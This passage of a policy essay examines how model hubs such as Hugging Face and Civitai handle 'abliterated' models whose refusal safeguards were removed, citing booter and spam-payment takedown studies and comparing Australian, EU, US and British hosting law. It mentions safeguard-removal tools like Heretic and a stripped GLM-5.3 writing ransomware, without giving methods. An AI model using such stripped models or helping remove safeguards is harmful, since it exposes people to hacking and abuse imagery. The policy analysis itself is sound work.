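*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of attack records and found that closing a single booter, a site that sells denial-of-service attacks, reduced attacks only briefly. When the FBI seized a group of these sites and arrested several people in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

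*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022. More than half the sites that police seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide still fell by 20 to 40 percent, but for six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures had very little effect. But the sites that came back lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors.

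That last figure is the most relevant one for model hubs, because the supply had hardly changed and most customers still didn't find it. But the comparison has an important weakness. A booter's customers must return to the site for every attack, so each closure interrupts them, whereas anyone who downloaded a model before its removal can keep using it. The booter results therefore apply best to Spaces and to sellers such as Abliteration, whose users also have to keep coming back.

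**Payments to spam sellers.** Around 2010, much of the world's junk email advertised counterfeit medicines, watches and software. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from these sellers and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. The sellers could replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but opening a new account to take card payments could take weeks and required a willing bank.

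*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) followed what happened next. Over two years, brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks. Sellers lost their accounts, and their business was disrupted. They responded by changing banks and screening customers to avoid the test buyers, so the brand owners had to keep making purchases and filing complaints. The study examined the sellers' banking relationships, and its results don't show how much less spam people received.

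Civitai's experience closely fits this history. Payment companies forced changes there within weeks that years of criticism had not, and then did the same at Tensor.Art. They could probably also force changes at a company that sells models stripped of safeguards, although sellers can now ask for cryptocurrency, which was barely an option in 2010. Payment companies cannot block free downloads, and the people who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face do not appear to have done it for money.

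### Futile, or just inconvenient enough?

This evidence could mean that removal is futile. A hub can't recall a file, and one surviving copy can supply everyone. The Civitai users saved thousands of models in just a few weeks, and somebody who can't find a particular deepfake model can train another on a good home computer in about 15 minutes. Tools such as Heretic have also made it easier to remove a language model's safeguards.

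The evidence could also mean that removal works mainly on people with little skill or patience. A teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate is unlikely to join an archiving group or learn to train an adapter. The copies of Civitai's models were on a well-known public site, but searching there for a celebrity's name did not bring them up. The booter figures suggest that such obstacles can turn away most customers even when the service returns within a day.

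These readings are compatible because they concern different people. A skilled attacker loses perhaps an afternoon when a hub removes a small stripped model. A casual user may give up if nothing else is as easy to use, but at present something usually is. Hugging Face still lists thousands of openly labelled stripped models, anyone with a browser can edit a photograph in its Spaces, and Abliteration sells access by the word. Removing one model from a page of similar ones is therefore unlikely to inconvenience anyone much.

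For a model as large as GLM-5.3, the sellers matter as much as the hubs, because customers could go to the sellers if only the hubs applied checks. If both applied them, an unskilled person would have few places left to go.

Download figures could settle much of this. For the Civitai ban, the most useful number would be

share of downloads that survived = monthly downloads of all copies after the ban ÷ monthly downloads of the same models before it

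The 15 million downloads Hawkins reported, spread over roughly 30 months, average about 500,000 a month. No one appears to have published monthly figures for the copies on Hugging Face and elsewhere, so the two used here are invented. If the copies were still being downloaded 450,000 times a month by the autumn of 2025, the ban achieved almost nothing. If they were being downloaded 50,000 times a month, it cut downloads by 90 percent, about as much as the police cut visits to the reopened booters.

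Counting surviving models is a poor substitute, because some models are far more popular than others. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the 10 percent that reappeared on Hugging Face might have accounted for most of the earlier downloads. Wagner and Cetinic could check this without help from the hubs, because they already have each model's download count from Civitai.

For a fair comparison, the "before" period should end before Civitai announced the ban, because people rushed to save copies afterwards, which would exaggerate the later fall. It would also help to compare the banned models with similar ones that Civitai left alone, since interest in older image generators may have been declining anyway. The hubs would need to separate downloads by people from those by automated programs, which can download the same file thousands of times.

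The hubs also know which accounts are new, so they can test whether removal works by making models harder to find. If it does, downloads by new users should fall much more than downloads by experienced users. If both fall equally and soon recover, people are finding other copies.

Hugging Face could run a smaller version of this test today on language models stripped of their safeguards. When it took down one abliterated GLM-5.3 in October, it left another from the same uploader online. The company could check whether, and by how much, downloads of the second model rose afterwards. A rise about as large as the first model's earlier downloads would mean that nearly everyone had switched.

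## What the law requires of hosts

The law mostly left Hugging Face free to choose which abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 to keep in October. Hosting law mainly concerns material that is illegal to publish, such as a pirated film or an image of child abuse. A language model that refuses nothing is usually legal to make and share, so a hub usually breaks no law by ignoring a complaint about one.

### A bargain designed for illegal content

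Under most hosting laws, a company is not liable for what its users upload unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to act quickly. The United States and the European Union adopted versions of this rule around 2000, when websites already carried far more material than their owners could read. If owners had been liable for all of it, few would have hosted other people's files.

Suppose somebody complains to a hub about an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3, giving the page's address and showing that the model answers almost every harmful request. The hub now knows what the model does, but the complainant has not identified a law that the upload breaks. If a criminal later uses the model to write ransomware, the crime happens on another computer, and the hub may never hear of it.

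Laws against hacking tools come closest to covering this case. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for attacking computer systems, if the distributor intends them for that use. Britain's Computer Misuse Act contains a similar offence. The version of GLM-5.3 that its makers tested by having it write ransomware might count as such a program. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and the makers could reply that security testers write ransomware too. These laws would be much harder to apply to a model that somebody abliterated for no particular purpose, since attacking computers is a small part of what it can do.

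Newer laws deal with AI models more directly, though mostly because of sexual images. Britain has banned certain files, the EU has banned certain tools, and Australia makes hubs act on what they learn about how people use a model.

### Australia's rules for model hubs

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) sets rules in Australia specifically for hubs, which it calls model distribution platforms. These are services that have "a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and let users upload them. Hugging Face, Civitai and ModelScope fit that description. The standard applies wherever a company is based, but only to the service it provides to people in Australia.

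Most of the duties concern child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. A hub must

- make uploaders promise that they have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of their model generating such material
- enforce that promise when it learns that somebody has broken it
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access, when it learns that people have used a hosted model to make such material
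- close the accounts of repeat offenders and keep them from opening new ones
- deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for such material
- investigate users' complaints and tell them the outcome.

If a case goes to court, the hub has to produce evidence of what it did to enforce its terms, so it has a good reason to keep records.

The complaints rule covers images that somebody makes at home with a downloaded model, even though these are not part of the hub's service. Australians can report them to the hub that supplied the model, and the hub must then investigate.

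The standard requires companies whose services can generate the worst material to test their models regularly and prevent such outputs. A hub that lets people run hosted models does not fall into that category, so Hugging Face's Spaces are not subject to the strictest duties, even though the company has far more control over them than over models that people download.

eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) explains how the regulator relaxed its draft after hearing that some duties were disproportionate and infeasible for hubs. Hubs no longer have to meet requirements on safety staffing, invest in new safety technology or assess possible safety features before changing the service. They also don't need set procedures for answering eSafety or a page telling users how to contact it.

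The draft would also have required hubs to report how many of their models people could foreseeably use to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Companies said they could not identify these models, so eSafety now asks only for the number found to have broken the hub's terms. A hub that checks its models less thoroughly can therefore report a lower number.

The companies' objection is weaker today for language models, if a hub could run a short refusal test on 3 million models for about $1 million. It is still strong for image generators, because testing whether a generator can produce child abuse images may mean producing them, which is normally a crime.

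### How Hugging Face came to change its terms

In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns about its compliance. Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms include the promise the standard requires, and they apply to all account holders, not just Australians.

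Hugging Face must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks. If it fails to take appropriate action, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

In the same announcement, eSafety reported that a British company had withdrawn from Australia three "nudify" services, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Australians had been visiting them about 100,000 times a month. eSafety had sent the company an official warning in September. eSafety got Hugging Face to change its terms worldwide, but it got the British company to withdraw the services only from Australia, so the company can presumably still offer them elsewhere.

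Neither result shows that Australia has restricted safeguard removal itself. Removing only a model's refusals about hacking does not clearly break the promise that Hugging Face now asks uploaders to make, but removing all its refusals is harder to reconcile with that promise, because pro-terror material includes written instructions for a terrorist act.

Another clause might go further. It requires a hub to make account holders follow the community standards in its terms, and to enforce that obligation in an "appropriate" way when it learns of a breach. Read literally, this could let eSafety enforce Hugging Face's own ban on malicious code. But what counts as appropriate depends partly on the risk to Australians and on the standard's purpose, which does extend to material that instructs people in crime. Nobody seems to have tested this reading. If it were right, hubs would have a reason to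 write vaguer community standards.

### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's main law on hosting, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal content it does not actually know of, provided it acts "expeditiously" once it does. It does not lose this immunity merely by searching its own service in good faith. Governments cannot require it to monitor everything it stores, so an EU country could not simply order Hugging Face to test all 3 million models for anything illegal.

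Hosts must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location and normally includes the sender's name and email address. If a careful host could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about the content and must act or risk liability.

A notice about an abliterated text model would usually fail because the sender could not adequately explain why the model is illegal. Even if the sender proved that the model refuses only 3 percent of harmful requests, the hub would still need a lawyer to work out whether any of the EU's 27 countries forbids distributing it. The DSA defines illegal content broadly, including information that is illegal because of its connection with an activity. That could cover a model sold as a tool for extortion, but is unlikely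 to cover one uploaded for research.

The DSA also protects uploaders. When a host removes content, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, it must normally tell the user why and name the law or term the user broke. Hugging Face would therefore have owed a European uploader an explanation for October's removal, although it gave none to the press. Larger platforms must also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers could search it to see how Hugging Face justifies removing stripped models.

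The platform must also describe its moderation rules in clear language and apply them objectively. Hugging Face's power to moderate "other types of Content" may conflict with that requirement.

Platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, for a reasonable time and after a warning. They must do the same to people who frequently send baseless notices. Someone who uploaded 50 text models with their safeguards removed would not meet the test for suspension unless the models were illegal.

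The DSA gives platforms no fixed deadline for removing anything. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of politicians, contrasts this with new American and British rules that give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. The brief also points out that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, though visitors without an account would also count towards the threshold. Small companies are exempt from many of the platform rules, including the one on repeat offenders.

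### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates the companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to developers who put systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A hub that only stores someone else's model has few duties under the Act, which does not change the DSA's hosting immunity.

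People who modify a general-purpose model can take on some of a developer's duties, but only after a large modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, and the original counts as posing systemic risk, the threshold becomes

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

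Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 took roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations, about 400 times less than the guidelines' threshold. Under the guidelines, removing the safeguards of one of the strongest open-weight models is therefore too small a change to make anyone responsible for the result.

The EU added stricter rules in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and developers had until December 2 to comply with the bans.

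A developer breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material, or by offering a general image generator if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The legislators list refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with filters, cleaner training data and ways for people to report abuse.

The general test applies only where people can get the banned output "without requiring significant technical modification". For open-weight models, much depends on whether courts decide that removing a model's refusals is a significant modification. If it is, the original developer is not responsible for what the modified version does. The developer would argue that few modifications are more technical than changing a model's weights. A regulator might reply that tools such as Heretic have automated the work, so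 almost anyone can do it in an evening. On that view, a developer who relies on refusals alone has not taken adequate measures, and may need to remove sexual images from the training data.

Responsibility could then pass to whoever made the change. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that someone who removes an open model's safeguards has created a new system and is liable for it. The amendment doesn't put it that way, but Köver's conclusion seems right for a person who turns an open image generator into an undressing tool and offers it to the public, because that person would be supplying a system intended for banned material.

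It is less clear whether the ban applies if the person publishes only the weights. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish blog post critical of internet regulation, Alexandersson (2026) notes that the usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems, but doubts that distributing weights alone falls under the ban. A Space is plainly a system because it has an interface, but an adapter file for undressing people might not be, even though loading it into a system takes only minutes.

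Alexandersson also says that the ban covers private individuals who use these tools, which seems doubtful because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. National criminal law may still apply to them.

The ban does not mention hubs, but it changes what they have to do. Before December, someone reporting an undressing tool on Hugging Face had to explain which national law it broke. Now they can cite the ban, and a clear notice about such a tool should give the hub the knowledge that triggers its duties under the DSA. The ban makes no such difference for text models stripped of their safeguards, because it covers images, video, audio and similar material.

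### The Commission's examination of Hugging Face

In July 2026 the Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings about Hugging Face (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The Commission pointed to the DSA and to parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect. The findings concerned image-editing Spaces (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

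The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal investigation or any other step against Hugging Face since. On December 2, the day the ban began to apply, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. All four belong to companies with services large enough for the Commission to supervise directly under the DSA.

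That may explain why Hugging Face was not on the list. National authorities do most of the enforcement for smaller platforms. The July complaint described by Loupia went to French bodies including Arcom, which enforces the DSA in France and may be better placed to act. Under the AI Act, national authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until January 8, 2027, so hubs can ask whether the ban covers weights.

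Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers looked weak on its first day, though that is too early to judge the law. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When tested with an AI-generated picture of a person, none of them rejected it on content grounds, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight models. The Qwen finding shows that a model can pass from a hub to a commercial service that the hub does not control.

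### The United States

American law protects hubs more than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information somebody else provided. In most civil cases, the host keeps this protection even after it learns the material is harmful or unlawful. It can also remove material in good faith without becoming liable for what it leaves up.

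If a hospital sued Hugging Face because a criminal had attacked it with a copy of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards, the company would probably reply that Section 230 protects it because the uploader provided the weights. That argument is strong for a download but weaker for a Space, where Hugging Face's own machines produce the output and a court might decide that the company helped create it. The hospital could also argue that the model is a defective product, so the lawsuit has nothing to do with publishing. Even if Section 230 didn't apply, the hospital would have to show that Hugging Face had a duty to prevent the attack. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Twitter's general knowledge that terrorists used its service was not enough to make it liable for a terrorist attack.

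Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, so prosecutors could charge a hub that knowingly helped an attacker. It doesn't block copyright claims either. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a host is safe from damages for users' infringement if it removes material after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the copyright owner sues.

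Meta used this procedure in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a DMCA notice about a program for downloading leaked copies of its first Llama model, and GitHub took the program down. The procedure is less useful for open-weight models, because their licences usually let people change the weights and share the result. A developer could write a licence that forbids removing safeguards and then send notices about copies without them. But it is unsettled whether US copyright protects weights at all, since it requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights.

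Copyright owners whose work was used to train a model might also send notices, but two European courts have disagreed on whether a model contains such works. In November 2025, the High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. A week later, a court in Munich decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither case was about a hub's duties or removed safeguards.

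The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, comes closer to ordinary notice and action, in which a host must assess reported content and decide whether to remove it. Since May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers deepfakes but not the models that made them. If an adapter's page on a hub displayed sexual sample images of an actress, she could have the images removed, but the Act would not require the hub to remove the adapter.

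No widely reported American ruling applies Section 230, the DMCA's protection for hosts or the Take It Down Act to a hub that stored another person's model weights. A hub's lawyers therefore have to predict how a court would classify a file that is both published material and a working tool.

### Britain's offence for image generators

In Britain, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence applies even if the police find no images. It covers an adapter trained for this purpose, but an ordinary image generator is not covered merely because somebody could misuse it.

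A company that stores such a tool for a user does not commit the offence if it didn't know about the file or removed it promptly after finding out. Under the separate Online Safety Act, services where users share content must also assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate measures against it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

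A similar offence for abliterated text models would criminalise security testers, researchers and anyone who had downloaded a model because they were tired of refusals.

### How the laws compare

The last column of the table is about language models that produce only text.

| Law | What triggers the host's duty | What the host must do | Maximum penalty | Reach over a stripped text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
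| Australian standard | Learning of a breach of the required terms, or of a model's use for child exploitation or pro-terror material | Enforce its terms, limit access, close repeat offenders' accounts | A$49.5 million | Partial, through terrorist instructions |
| EU Digital Services Act | A clear notice, or other knowledge of illegal content | Act quickly, give reasons, suspend repeat offenders | 6% of worldwide turnover | Only if another law makes the model illegal |
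| EU AI Act ban | No direct trigger for hosts, but a banned tool is illegal content under the DSA | See the DSA; developers must add safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for developers and users | None in practice |
| US Section 230 | None | Nothing, even after a complaint | None | None |
| US DMCA | A valid copyright notice | Remove, restore after an unanswered counter-notice, close repeat infringers' accounts | Loss of protection, with damages of up to $150,000 per work | Only if the upload infringes copyright |
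| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown | Remove the image and known copies within 48 hours | More than $50,000 per violation | None |
| British image-generator offence | Learning that a file is such a tool | Remove it promptly | Five years in prison | Almost none |

### Whether hosts should be more liable

A rule that makes hosts liable only for illegal content they know about can discourage them from looking for it. If a hub tested every image adapter, it would have to remove the illegal ones it found or risk liability, so it may prefer to wait for complaints. The DSA partly corrects this by letting hosts search without losing their immunity, but it gives them little reason to start. Hugging Face's piecemeal removal of deepfake models fits that pattern.

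Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, who appeared in deepfake pornography or on pages associated with it. Under the present rules, each of them has to find and report the material. Stricter liability would move that work to companies. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to have duties of their own, and want the EU's nudifier ban to cover misuse of open-weight models.

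They also recommend liability for "failure to prevent", which Britain already uses for bribery and fraud. A company is guilty if people acting for it commit the offence, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to stop them. The same principle could make a hub liable for what its uploaders do. The hub might defend itself by showing that it searched for obvious labels, blocked copies of models it had already removed and tested the most capable models it hosts.

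The main objection is that a host pays for leaving up a bad model but loses almost nothing by removing a good one. If a hub earns v from keeping a model online and would pay a penalty F if it turned out to be illegal, the hub does better by removing it whenever the chance of illegality p satisfies

p > v ÷ F

A hub has a financial incentive to remove even models that are probably legal, because its calculation leaves out the researchers and security testers who need them. To use invented figures, if an upload were worth $10 to the hub and the penalty were $1 million, the hub would be better off financially removing any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being illegal. The incentive could grow after Nvidia buys Hugging Face, if regulators base fines on the turnover of the whole group.

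In 2018 the US Congress removed part of Section 230's protection to fight sex trafficking, and within days Craigslist closed its personals section. Congress's audit office reported in 2021 that other sites had moved abroad, where investigators found it harder to get evidence, and that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. Those sites' business was closer to sex trafficking than a general model hub's is to the removal of safeguards, so a hub might well react even more cautiously to a similar change.

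Developers of open models could respond in the same way. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, warns that making them liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The EU's legislators partly addressed this concern by asking for safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system and by taking account of how its developer released it, including as open source.

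Relocation is a more serious problem with hubs than with most websites, because any server can hold a model's files and users can still reach a company that has left their country. But a service that moves loses some of its audience, as the police operations against booters showed, and a company with European offices or customers can't leave as easily as an anonymous site can.

A duty to take specified steps would avoid much of the pressure on hubs to remove too much, because a hub that had taken those steps would have met its duty even if it missed a model. Legislators would also have to decide which stripped text models a hub must restrict. They could use a combined test of refusals and hacking ability as the legal standard, which a hub could already adopt voluntarily. A security tester who was refused access would then have a specific decision to appeal.
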